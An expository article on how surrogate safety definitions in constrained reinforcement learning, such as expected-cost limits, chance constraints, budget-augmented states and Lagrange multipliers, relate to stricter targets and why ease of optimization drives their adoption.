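# How Ease of Optimization Shapes Which Definitions of Safety Are Adopted

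## What it means for a safety definition to be easy to optimize

A safety definition is a mathematical condition that determines which systems count as safe. Engineers need one whenever they want an algorithm to search for a system that is both useful and safe, such as a robot controller or a language model. They usually start with a short, strict condition, such as that a robot must never hit a person. Algorithms often handle such conditions badly, so researchers replace them with conditions that algorithms handle well, such as a cap on the average number of collisions. This practice is common in reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also occurs in financial risk management, planning, fairness research and the defence of image classifiers against attack.

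The target notion is the property people say they want, and the surrogate is the easier property an algorithm optimizes instead. The two often have the same name, so the substitution is easy to miss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that treating safety as one concept is a common mistake, and that papers on "safe" reinforcement learning solve different problems. Some keep an average cost below a limit. Others require that the system never leave a safe region, or forbid unsafe behaviour during learning as well as after it.

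### Policies, costs and the set a constraint accepts

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A self-driving car's policy takes in the state of the road and returns how hard to press the accelerator or brake. Traffic is unpredictable, so a single policy can produce many different drives. A cost is a number that measures harm or rule-breaking at a step or in an output, such as how many km/h the car is over the speed limit in a given second. A constraint limits some summary of the costs. An expected-cost constraint limits the average cost over all the drives a policy could produce. A chance constraint limits the probability that something unsafe happens, and an almost-sure constraint must hold with probability one.

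*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes seven constraint formulations in the same form. Each constraint is a function $f$ of the policy $\pi$, and it accepts the policies with $f(\pi) \le 0$, which make up the feasible set. The algorithm looks for the policy in that set with the highest expected reward. The formulations differ only in $f$, so comparing two safety definitions means comparing the sets of policies they accept.

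Small differences between the set of policies a surrogate accepts and the set the target accepts matter because an optimizer searches for the policy with the highest reward instead of picking one at random. If the surrogate accepts a few policies that speed, which the target rejects, and saving time earns reward, the best accepted policy will tend to be one that speeds.

### Three relations between surrogate and target

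Suppose the target rule "never drive above 100 km/h" is replaced with a surrogate that limits average speed to 100 km/h. Every drive that obeys the target also obeys the surrogate, but a drive of half an hour at 60 km/h and half an hour at 140 km/h obeys only the surrogate. A surrogate is a relaxation if it accepts everything the target accepts and some things the target rejects.

A hard limit of 80 km/h errs the other way. Every drive that keeps to it meets the target, but it also rules out a drive at a steady 95 km/h that the target would accept. It is a conservative approximation, meaning a surrogate that accepts only what the target accepts. The limit reduces performance, since 100 km of motorway now takes 75 minutes where the target would have allowed 60.

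A limit on engine revolutions is a non-nested surrogate, meaning that it neither implies the target nor follows from it. Suppose the car does 120 km/h in top gear at 3,000 revolutions per minute, and the limit is 3,000. The surrogate allows a drive at 115 km/h in top gear, which the target forbids, and it forbids a climb in second gear at 50 km/h and 3,500 revolutions per minute, which the target allows. The surrogate is tempting because engine speed and road speed usually rise together, but satisfying either the surrogate or the target does not guarantee satisfying the other.

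These relations depend on the thresholds as well as on the quantity measured. Lowering the average-speed limit to 70 rules out the steady drive at 95 but still allows half an hour at 20 followed by half an hour at 120. This change turns the rule from a relaxation into a non-nested surrogate without bringing it closer to a guarantee. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where accumulated cost must stay within a budget at every moment, like the fuel in a tank. Policies that are optimal under an expected-cost or chance constraint can exceed this budget by an arbitrary amount, and shrinking the budget until the resulting policy complies can sacrifice an arbitrary amount of reward.

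However, a constraint on an average can sometimes be as strict as an almost-sure one. Suppose the car incurs a cost of 1 for every second above 100 km/h, and the expected total must be zero. Since no second has a negative cost, the average can be zero only if violations have probability zero, so the expected-cost constraint accepts exactly the policies that an almost-sure version of the target accepts. McMahan and Zhu note this overlap: avoiding dangerous states is a special case of both kinds of constraint, with costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of 0. The average-speed rule was weaker because it let slow stretches offset fast ones. A budget above zero similarly lets drives without violations offset drives with them.

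Operations research has its own terms for these relations. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) defines a "safe approximation", or inner approximation, as a set of constraints whose feasible set lies inside that of the original. Two surrogates can both be safe approximations of the same target without either being stricter than the other. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) gives an example for chance constraints that cover several conditions at once under uncertain probabilities. One standard approximation uses CVaR, the average loss over a specified worst fraction of outcomes. Another replaces the constraint with a more restrictive one for each condition. In general, neither approximation's feasible set contains the other's.

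### What makes a definition convenient

Five properties do most of the work, and a definition can have some of them without the rest.

One is that the quantity adds up over time steps. Reward in reinforcement learning is a sum over steps, and if cost is a sum too, the machinery built for reward applies to it unchanged. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the popularity of expected-cost limits. Write $V_r$ and $V_c$ for a policy's expected total reward and cost. If both discount the future at the same rate, then for any number $\lambda$

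$$V_{r+\lambda c} = V_r + \lambda V_c,$$

so an algorithm can fold the cost into the reward and carry on as before. The top speed of a drive does not split up like this, and neither does the probability of at least one violation. Wachi and colleagues describe limits on that probability as quite challenging to solve directly, and report that most work on them falls back on approximations or special assumptions.

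One such approximation limits the expected number of violations instead of the probability of a violation. If a policy speeds for ten seconds in one drive out of a thousand, the probability of a violation is 0.001 and the expected number of speeding seconds is 0.01. The expected number is never smaller than the probability (Boole's inequality), so a cap on it also caps the probability. In this case the additive definition is a conservative approximation, so choosing it for convenience makes the safety requirement stricter.

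A safety definition is also easier to optimize if it has a useful gradient. Developers train most modern learning systems by gradient descent. The gradient of a function shows how its value changes when each adjustable parameter changes slightly. The algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the function fastest. Yes-or-no criteria don't show the algorithm which way to move. Grosse explains in *Training a Classifier* that when a system sorts examples into two classes, its error rate has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no answer. The remedy is to use a surrogate loss, a substitute function that is easier to optimize. Likewise, "did the car exceed 100 km/h?" has the same answer at 130 km/h and at 129, while the excess speed falls from 30 km/h to 29.

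Smoothing a criterion need not weaken it. The probability of a violation is the average of a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the safety limit. *Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Approaches for Affine Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programs* (2022) replaces the step with continuous functions that lie above or below it, which gives two families of feasible sets, one more restrictive than the original and one more relaxed. A researcher who wants a smooth function can therefore choose whether it makes the criterion stricter or looser. However, as the smoothing shrinks to zero, neither family is guaranteed to converge to the original set unless further conditions hold.

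Gradient descent uses only local information, so it can settle in a minimum that is not the lowest. This cannot happen in a convex problem, where every local minimum is also a global one, as a Princeton University lecture states. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar wrote in 1993, as quoted on a University of Waterloo page, that "the great watershed in optimization" is between convex and nonconvex problems, not linear and nonlinear ones. Training a neural network is a nonconvex problem, so a smooth surrogate gives gradient descent a direction to move in but does not guarantee where it will end up.

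A convenient definition can also be estimated from samples. An average cost can be estimated by running the policy many times and taking the mean, with a typical error that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Rare events are harder to estimate. A policy that crashes in one drive out of 10,000 will complete 1,000 test drives without a crash about nine times in ten. An almost-sure constraint is even harder to verify, since no finite number of clean drives can establish that the probability of a crash is zero. The choice of objective also affects what learning theory can guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin recall in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable* that for the classic objectives, discounted and finite-horizon sums of reward, some algorithms find a near-optimal policy with high probability from a finite amount of data and computation.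 No such guarantee covers general requirements about an unlimited future, such as "keep returning to the depot for ever".

The last factor is how long it takes to find an exact solution. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give fast methods for all of those problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026). The known exact algorithms can take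 exponential time in bad cases. Two choices at each of 60 steps already give more than a billion billion possible plans.

According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), linear programming, a convex method, finds optimal policies under expected-cost constraints in polynomial time if the policies may act at random. For the other standard types of constraint, the problem is NP-hard even if policies may act at random. McMahan and Zhu prove this for a budget that must never be exceeded by using the knapsack problem, a classic NP-hard problem. A hiker considers items one by one and either packs or leaves each. An item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the knapsack's capacity is the budget, so a policy that solves the constrained problem also solves the knapsack problem. The construction needs only one state and two actions.

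Hardness concerns the worst case. Fortnow points out that solvers and neural networks could still do well on the problems people care about, and McMahan and Zhu themselves give an efficient exact method for costs that need few digits. Some strict rules also avoid the hardness. The rule against ever exceeding 100 km/h can be written as an expected-cost constraint with a budget of zero, which the same linear programs can handle like any other expected-cost constraint when the model of the car is known and finite. The knapsack difficulty arises when costs accumulate towards a positive budget.

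### Defining, solving and checking

A safety claim can lose strength in three places, of which the definition is the most visible. Most methods for safe learning solve a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on average cumulative cost. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) describes this as a relaxation, because even the optimal solution can satisfy the limit while individual runs break the condition that was supposed to hold at every step. *SteinGate* (2026) attributes the problem to averaging, which lets many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe. Better algorithms cannot fix it, because the policy already meets its specification.

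A safety guarantee can also weaken when the problem is solved. McMahan keeps the strict definitions but accepts approximate solutions. The algorithm returns a policy with at least the optimal reward, but the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount $\epsilon$. "Total cost at most $B$, with probability one" becomes "at most $B+\epsilon$, with probability one", and a chance constraint is loosened by $\epsilon$ in both the budget and the permitted probability. The method rounds running costs to multiples of a small unit, so a smaller unit improves accuracy but takes more computing time. This seems much better than relaxing the definition, since the user chooses the size of the possible violation in advance, whereas McMahan and Zhu showed that the violation under an expected-cost limit can be arbitrarily large. Deep learning methods seldom give users this control. In the survey by Wachi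 and colleagues, several of the most widely implemented algorithms for expected-cost limits have no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training, so a trained policy may violate even the expected-cost limit.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit about how it checks its safety constraint. The constraint is an expected cost, which would take infinitely many runs to compute, so the experiments report an average over finitely many evaluation runs. The paper also proves that its guarantee holds with high probability over the randomness of the learning process. This differs from a chance constraint on the system's behaviour, because the guarantee limits only the average cost, and a single run may exceed that limit.

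A surrogate used for training need not be the standard used for checking, because checking is a separate step. For example, people who train a classifier on a smooth loss still report its error rate. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses this separation to handle a chance constraint. Solving for a single random scenario is easy but too lax, while the usual safe approximation is too cautious, so the method solves many single-scenario problems with an adjustable safety margin. It then scores every candidate on a large set of validation scenarios and returns the best one that meets the original constraint on that set. The method uses the surrogates only to generate candidates, so their weakness does little harm as long as the validation scenarios resemble the real ones and include enough rare cases.

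Whenever a convenient definition of safety replaces another, four questions apply: what the researchers wanted, what they adopted and the reason they gave, how the two differ logically and in measured results, and whether a stricter definition could have been optimized as easily. The last question is the hardest to answer. A proof of NP-hardness does not settle it, because approximate or specialized methods may still work well. The surrogate's popularity does not settle it either, because that may be due more to available software than to any real obstacle. The best evidence comes from cases where someone has tried to optimize the stricter definition and measured how much harder it was.

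## Limits on average cost in reinforcement learning

The standard mathematical model for safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, a reward for each step and the probability of each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the system got there. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit $\xi$ on the expected total. If an episode, meaning one complete run of the task, lasts $H$ steps, a policy $\pi$ has the expected cost

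$$V_c^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h\, c(s_h,a_h)\right],$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later costs count for less. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with $V_c^{\pi} \le \xi$.

People usually want a limit that holds in every episode, for example that a delivery robot never drains its battery before it gets home. The expected-cost constraint is a relaxation of such a limit. It allows every policy that keeps the total cost within $\xi$ in every episode, since the average is then within $\xi$ too, but it also allows policies that exceed $\xi$ in some episodes if the cost is low enough in others.

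### Visit counts and memoryless policies

Cost and reward have the same form here, so an algorithm can combine them into one objective. When engineers have a complete model of a task with few enough states to list, they can also write the problem as a linear program that solves for visit counts instead of searching over policies directly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected cost is $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, both linear in the counts. The counts must also be non-negative, and the system must leave each state as often as it starts in it or enters it. These conditions are linear too, so standard solvers find the best counts quickly.

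The counts can be turned back into a policy that, in each state, takes each action in proportion to its count. If a robot visits a junction six times on average and turns left on five of those visits, the policy turns left with probability 5/6. This policy reproduces the counts exactly and needs no memory, because its probabilities depend only on the current state. Every policy with memory therefore has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected reward and cost. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, credit this result to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. It greatly reduces the search, because policies that depend on history can be ignored and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run.

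### Why researchers adopted it

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), at OpenAI, made the most explicit case for the model in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. The paper also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards and fragile objects.

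One practical reason was that constrained methods had already worked with deep neural networks on complicated control problems. The other reasons were conceptual. Without constraints, a designer has to express danger as a penalty in the reward. A small penalty produces unsafe behaviour, a large one can stop the system from learning anything, and nobody can work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. A constraint lets the designer state the requirement directly. Ray and colleagues add that safety engineers already think in terms of staying away from hazards, and that reducing cost below a certain point tends to bring no useful gain in safety. They also expect constraints to transfer between tasks, since a cost for striking a human applies whatever product is being assembled, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

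Ray and colleagues argue that developers can learn cost functions from human feedback, just as they learn rewards. They were replying to critics who had objected that a badly designed cost function is as dangerous as a badly designed reward, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost function.

These are good arguments for constraints, but they aren't reasons to limit an average rather than a probability or a worst case. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints and CVaR limits as possible extensions, and one of the methods they cite as evidence of scalability sets a separate limit for each state. Safety Gym itself only reports a cost at each step and lets users choose the constraint and threshold. The limit on the average comes from the paper's experiments, which capped the expected number of unsafe steps at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The paper opens by saying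 that robots working with people "should never cause injury", but a policy can meet this limit with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or with one episode in forty that is unsafe at every step and no unsafe steps in the others. The paper's measure of safety during training is also an average, the cost per step over the whole run. Ray and colleagues concede that a run with wild swings in cost can score the same as a steady one.

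A plainer explanation for the popularity of averages is that they have the same additive form as reward, which Wachi and colleagues call a "high affinity" with reward. Their survey's table of representative methods has 46 entries, and five public software collections (Safety Starter Agents, FSRL, OSRL, SafePO and OmniSafe) implement some of them.

| What must stay within the limit | Entries | In at least one shared library |
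|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 22 | 13 |
| Expected time in unsafe states | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | 4 | 0 |
| Expected cost at each step | 4 | 0 |
| Total cost, with probability one | 2 | 2 |
| Cost at each step, with probability one, fixed limit | 8 | 0 |
| Cost at each step, with probability one, changing limit | 2 | 0 |

Wachi and colleagues chose these works as examples, so the counts are not a census of the field. Still, 30 of the 46 entries limit an expectation, and expected total cost alone accounts for nearly half. The library column may matter as much as the counts. Wachi and colleagues say that the easiest way to start is to use an algorithm from one of the shared libraries, and as of 2024 someone who followed that advice would nearly always end up with an average-cost limit. Some of its popularity could therefore be self-sustaining. The survey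 also describes limits on single steps as easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice, yet no method for single-step limits had reached a shared library.

### Five units of damage

Memoryless policies are enough for an average-cost limit, but Castellano and colleagues show with a tiny example that they are not enough for a strict one. A system starts in a circle and can go left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the system to the circle. Going right ends the episode. The designer wants at most five units of damage.

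Suppose first that the limit applies to the average. A memoryless policy goes left with some fixed probability $p$ each time, so the expected number of left moves is $p/(1-p)$. Setting this equal to 5 gives the optimal memoryless policy, $p = 5/6$, which earns an expected reward of 5. The damage in a single episode varies widely, though, because the policy goes left with the same probability at every visit, however much damage it has already done. One episode in six ends with no damage and no reward. Damage exceeds five units if the policy goes left six times in a row, which has probability $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%. About 16% of episodes reach ten units or more.

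A policy with memory can go left exactly five times and then turn right. It also earns 5 and never exceeds the limit, so the stricter behaviour loses no reward here. This policy and the coin-tossing one have the same average visit counts, five left moves and one right move per episode, so they correspond to the same solution of the linear program. Optimizing the average therefore does not favour the stricter policy, and the usual way of turning counts into a policy yields the coin-tossing version.

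Lowering the limit on the average does not fix this. With a limit of 1, the optimal memoryless policy goes left half the time and exceeds five units in $(1/2)^6$, or about 1.6%, of episodes, but its expected reward drops from 5 to 1. The only memoryless policy that never exceeds five units is to always go right, which earns no reward.

In a second version of the example, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The policy with memory now keeps going left until it has used up its five units of allowed damage. It always earns at least 5 and averages about 8.3. The memoryless policy for the average limit has the same expected reward, but its results again vary widely, and many episodes earn almost nothing.

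### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The policy with memory has to remember only one number, which is how much more damage is allowed. Castellano and colleagues add this remaining budget to the state. In the left-or-right example, the circle becomes six states, with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 units left. A unit of damage within the budget moves the system down one level. The system incurs a new cost of 1 only if it does damage with 0 units left. The original rule, that damage is at most five units with probability one, becomes the requirement that the expected total of this new cost is zero. This is a limit on average cost in a somewhat larger problem, so memoryless policies are sufficient again.

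Wachi and colleagues give the general version for discounted costs. The budget $\eta$ starts at the limit $\xi$ and changes after each step according to

$$\eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma}, \qquad \eta_0 = \xi.$$

If costs are never negative, keeping an episode's discounted total cost within $\xi$ is equivalent to keeping the cost of each step within the budget left at that step.

Strict limits become trainable when the state includes the budget, because an algorithm can then tell from a single step whether an action overspends, and can forbid or penalize that action without waiting for the episode to end. McMahan and Zhu track the accumulated cost, remove every action that could break the budget, and show that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the remaining actions. The survey credits the budget idea partly to Sauté RL, a 2022 method by Sootla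 and colleagues. Sauté RL and its relative Simmer RL are the two library methods for limiting total cost with probability one. Their safety guarantee applies only after training has converged.

The strict version can also need less data. Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest budget from which each action is still safe. For this, a learner needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to try each of the $A$ actions in each of the $S$ states

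$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2S^2A}{\delta}$$

times, where $\mu$ is the smallest probability of any outcome that can happen at all. Finding a policy with nearly optimal reward takes a number of samples that grows with the square of the required accuracy and with the cube of the effective length of the task. Neither appears in the formula for budgets. The catch is $\mu$. If a hazard strikes once in 10,000 attempts, the learner needs tens of thousands of trials of every action, and most of them will look harmless.

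When a limit applies to each step, the system can reach a state where every action breaks it. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a remaining budget of 0.1 when every available action costs 0.5. They started from planetary exploration, where one violation can end a mission, so a guarantee "on average" is of little use. Their method, MASE, estimates each action's cost and the uncertainty of that estimate, and permits only actions whose cost almost certainly fits the budget. If no such action exists, the system makes an emergency stop, starts a new episode and receives a penalty for reaching that state. In experiments on Safety Gym tasks, MASE violated no constraints, even during training.

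This result depends on being able to stop at any time, which is easier in a simulator or a warehouse than on Mars. The survey's table shows the same tradeoff. Seven of the eight methods for a fixed limit at each step guarantee safety during training, compared with only one of the 17 methods that learn by interaction under a limit on the expected total. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues note that theoretical work with such guarantees often relies on strong assumptions, such as that the designer already knows how the system moves from state to state.

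### When the budget can take many values

Adding the budget to the state multiplies the number of states by the number of values the budget can take. With whole-number costs and a budget of 100, there are 101 values, but twenty optional purchases at arbitrary prices can add up to more than a million different totals. That is why McMahan and Zhu's knapsack construction is NP-hard even though it has only one state and two actions. Its costs and rewards are deterministic whole numbers, but they can be very large. With two such limits, finding any policy that satisfies both is NP-hard, which rules out an efficient approximation that respects them.

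Linear programming works for limits on average cost but does not carry over to strict limits, because a small cut in a strict limit can make the best reward drop sharply. Suppose a task has a cost of 5 and a reward of 10, and the limit falls from 5 to 4.99. If the limit is strict, the system can no longer do the task, and the best reward falls from 10 to 0. If the limit applies to the average, the system can choose at random, doing the task with probability 0.998 and earning 9.98 on average.

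The advantage of average-cost limits depends on allowing random policies as well as on adding up costs. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that the expected-cost problem is also NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic. There are practical reasons to require this, since few passengers would want a car that changes lanes at random. McMahan and Zhu show that randomness brings no benefit under a limit that holds at every moment, since for every random policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much reward at no greater cost.

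McMahan's 2024 paper then gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for deterministic policies. The user chooses a tolerance, and the running time grows only polynomially as the problem gets larger or the tolerance smaller. The scheme handles a single limit, which can apply to expected cost, to total cost with probability one, or to accumulated cost at every moment. Whether polynomial-time approximation was possible for deterministic policies under an expected-cost limit had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

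The scheme reverses the problem by finding the lowest cost at which a policy can earn a given reward. The state tracks the reward still to be earned instead of the remaining budget. The algorithm then rounds the rewards to keep the number of states manageable. Rounding can slightly lower the policy's reward, but it cannot push the cost over the limit. McMahan's later scheme, from 2025, achieves the full reward but slightly exceeds the budget.

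For a single limit on a small, fully known task, strict constraints are much less of an obstacle than one would expect from the term "NP-hard". The gap in difficulty between strict and average-cost limits is larger for several limits at once, and for a limit on the probability of failure, where McMahan reports that efficient approximation is provably impossible in general. These results probably don't explain much about common practice in deep reinforcement learning, though. Nobody can list the states of a Safety Gym robot, so neither the linear program nor the approximation schemes apply there. Average costs still have the advantage of being additive in that setting, but a system that includes the budget in its state keeps most of that advantage.

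### The argument for a limit of zero

The limit of 25 remained in use after the experiments in which it first appeared. Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Safety Gym, is now a common benchmark, and Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, cite 25 as a typical threshold there. They accept positive limits for costs such as battery use or wear, where some amount is normal, but reject them for collisions because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They argue that a positive threshold confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. Engineers end up adjusting the number until training works, although it was meant to represent how much harm is tolerable.

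Their alternative keeps the expected-cost form and sets the limit to zero. As with the speeding car, an average of zero rules out violations if costs are never negative, so the same mathematics can express the strict definition. A limit close to zero still restricts how often violations occur. If each violation costs at least 1 and there is no discounting, an average of 0.01 means that at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation, whereas with an average of 25, every episode could contain one. Discounting weakens positive limits further, though it doesn't affect a limit of zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision with a cost of 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so a policy can stay within a positive limit if its accidents happen late.

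The strict limit is easier to state than to train an agent to meet. Wagner and colleagues ran ten existing algorithms with a limit of zero on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks and measured the share of episodes without a violation. On easier tasks, such as keeping a hopping robot below a speed limit, several algorithms reached 100%. On a harder task, driving a simple robot to a series of goals among many hazards, the safest algorithm completed 88% of episodes without a violation, but its reward was negative. Another algorithm earned a good reward but completed only 34% of episodes without a violation.

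Part of the trouble comes from how some algorithms react to a violation. Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known method from 2017, ignores reward and cuts cost as fast as it can until the policy is safe again. Suppose a robot can earn reward only in a room that also contains a hazard. The best safe policy is to enter the room and avoid the hazard. But while the robot still sometimes touches the hazard, staying out of the room also lowers the cost, so the algorithm can learn to stay out permanently. SB-TRPO, proposed by Wagner and colleagues, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. On the driving task, it was safe in 68% of episodes and earned a clearly positive reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealized version reaches zero cost and the best safe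 reward in finite problems whenever a zero-cost policy exists. They attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods.

In the paper's other experiment, raising the limit from 0 to 15 made the existing algorithms much less safe on the easier tasks and gained hardly any reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. No algorithm got close to zero on the hard tasks, which could make a positive limit look more realistic, but an imperfect optimizer still seems to end up safer with a limit of zero, at least in these simulations.

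### Limits on realized and worst-case cost

A limit of zero suits harms that a system can avoid. When some harm is unavoidable, the limit has to be positive, as in medicine, where every useful dose has some toxicity. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) limits the realized cost, meaning the toxicity that a patient actually experiences, instead of its expected value. The paper studies contextual bandits, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning in which the algorithm makes one decision per case and that decision does not affect later cases.

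In their model, a larger dose increases both the average toxicity and its variability. Let $g$ be the effect of the dose on a scale from 0 to 1, $m$ the patient's expected toxicity at full dose and $\tau$ the limit. An expected-cost rule requires $g\,m \le \tau$. To keep the realized toxicity below $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$g\left(m + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau,$$

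where $\kappa$ bounds the size of the random variation. Take a patient with $m = 0.5$, a limit of 0.5 and $\kappa = 0.1$. The expected-cost rule allows the full dose, at which roughly half of such patients would exceed the limit if the variation is symmetric. With $\delta = 0.01$, the stricter rule allows a dose with 62% of the full effect. This is a conservative approximation of a chance constraint, and the algorithm can apply it as easily as the average rule, since only a constant has changed.

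In the experiments, the stricter algorithm broke the limit in 0.02% of rounds, while one that constrained only the expected cost broke it in 13% to 24%, depending on the threshold. Dragazis and Pacchiano also prove that their algorithm learns at the best possible rate for problems of this kind. But they compare its reward with that of the best policy under the same strict rule, so the proof does not show how much benefit patients lose through the lower doses. The method also assumes that doctors already know how the effect grows with the dose.

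Other recent work applies a worst-case requirement to an average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with a robot whose dynamics the designer does not know exactly. Checking every plausible model of the robot is intractable, so the algorithm draws a finite number of models and requires the policy to keep expected cost within a limit in all of them. The formal guarantee can require many models, though far fewer were enough in the experiments. Because the limit is on expected cost, good runs can still make up for bad ones within each model.

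Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) also limit average cost in *TCRL*, a defence against tampering with a robot's sensors. They consider an attacker who distorts the observations a little more at each step. Their constraint replaces the ordinary expected cost with the expected cost when the attacker always provokes the most harmful action within reach. A neural network learns to estimate this quantity, so the designers don't have to train an attacker as well. In the most favourable comparison across four tasks, the method reduced average cost under attack by a factor of 190. The constraint assumes the worst about the attacker but averages over all other sources of chance, including the robot's surroundings.

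## Lagrange multipliers: turning a safety limit into a price

Deep learning methods work on tasks too large for the linear program, so they need another way to limit average cost. The most widely used is a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable price per unit of cost, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm multiplies the cost by this price, subtracts the result from the reward, and trains as usual. A second, much simpler rule raises the price when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when it is below.

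### Setting the price

The problem is still to maximize the expected reward $V_r^\pi$ among policies whose expected cost $V_c^\pi$ is at most $\xi$. The Lagrangian combines the two in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - \xi), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

A policy that exceeds the limit by 10 units loses $10\lambda$, and a policy that stays below the limit receives a credit. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push $L$ towards minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ indefinitely. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $V_r^\pi$. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem. We write $P^*$ for its reward.

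Algorithms reverse the order, because it is easier to fix the price first and then look for the best policy. With $\lambda$ fixed, $\lambda\xi$ is a constant, so what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$ at each step. Let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ at that price. It is never below $P^*$, since the constrained solution is one of the available policies and its credit cannot be negative. The price that minimizes $d(\lambda)$ gives the tightest upper bound on $P^*$, called $D^*$, and $D^* - P^*$ is the duality gap. Finding this price is a convex problem however complicated the task, because $d$ is the maximum of many straight lines, one for each policy.

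Training alternates between two updates. The algorithm first improves the policy at the current price $\lambda_k$. It then estimates the average cost and sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_k} - \xi)\right).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, an average cost of 35 against a limit of 25 raises the multiplier by 0.1. In theory, the policy should be optimal for each value of the multiplier before the multiplier changes. That would take a full training run per update, so practical algorithms update the policy and the multiplier together, changing the multiplier more slowly.

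*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) points out that a fixed penalty is the special case $\eta = 0$. The engineer chooses $\lambda$ once and never changes it. The limit $\xi$ then has no effect on training, because it appears only in a constant term.

### Why reversing the order can be harmless

The duality gap can be large when a problem is not convex. Reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy, but Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for limits on expected discounted cost. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded, that at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition), and that the allowed policies include all randomized ones.

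The proof uses the visit counts from which the previous section built the linear program. Suppose the best policy under a limit of 10 earns 4, and the best policy under a limit of 30 earns 8. Some policy has visit counts halfway between theirs. Reward and cost are both linear in the counts, so this policy earns 6 at a cost of at most 20. The best reward under a limit of 20 is therefore at least 6. By the same argument, a graph of the best reward against the limit never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, so at any limit some straight line touches the graph from above. The slope of that line is the optimal price.

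This argument applies only to limits on expected values. A half-and-half mixture of a policy with a worst-case cost of 0 and one with a worst-case cost of 10 has a worst case of 10, not 5. Visit counts also don't determine the probability of exceeding a budget, as the five-units example showed. If the state includes the remaining budget, however, exceeding it can be counted as a cost at the step where it happens, and the argument applies again.

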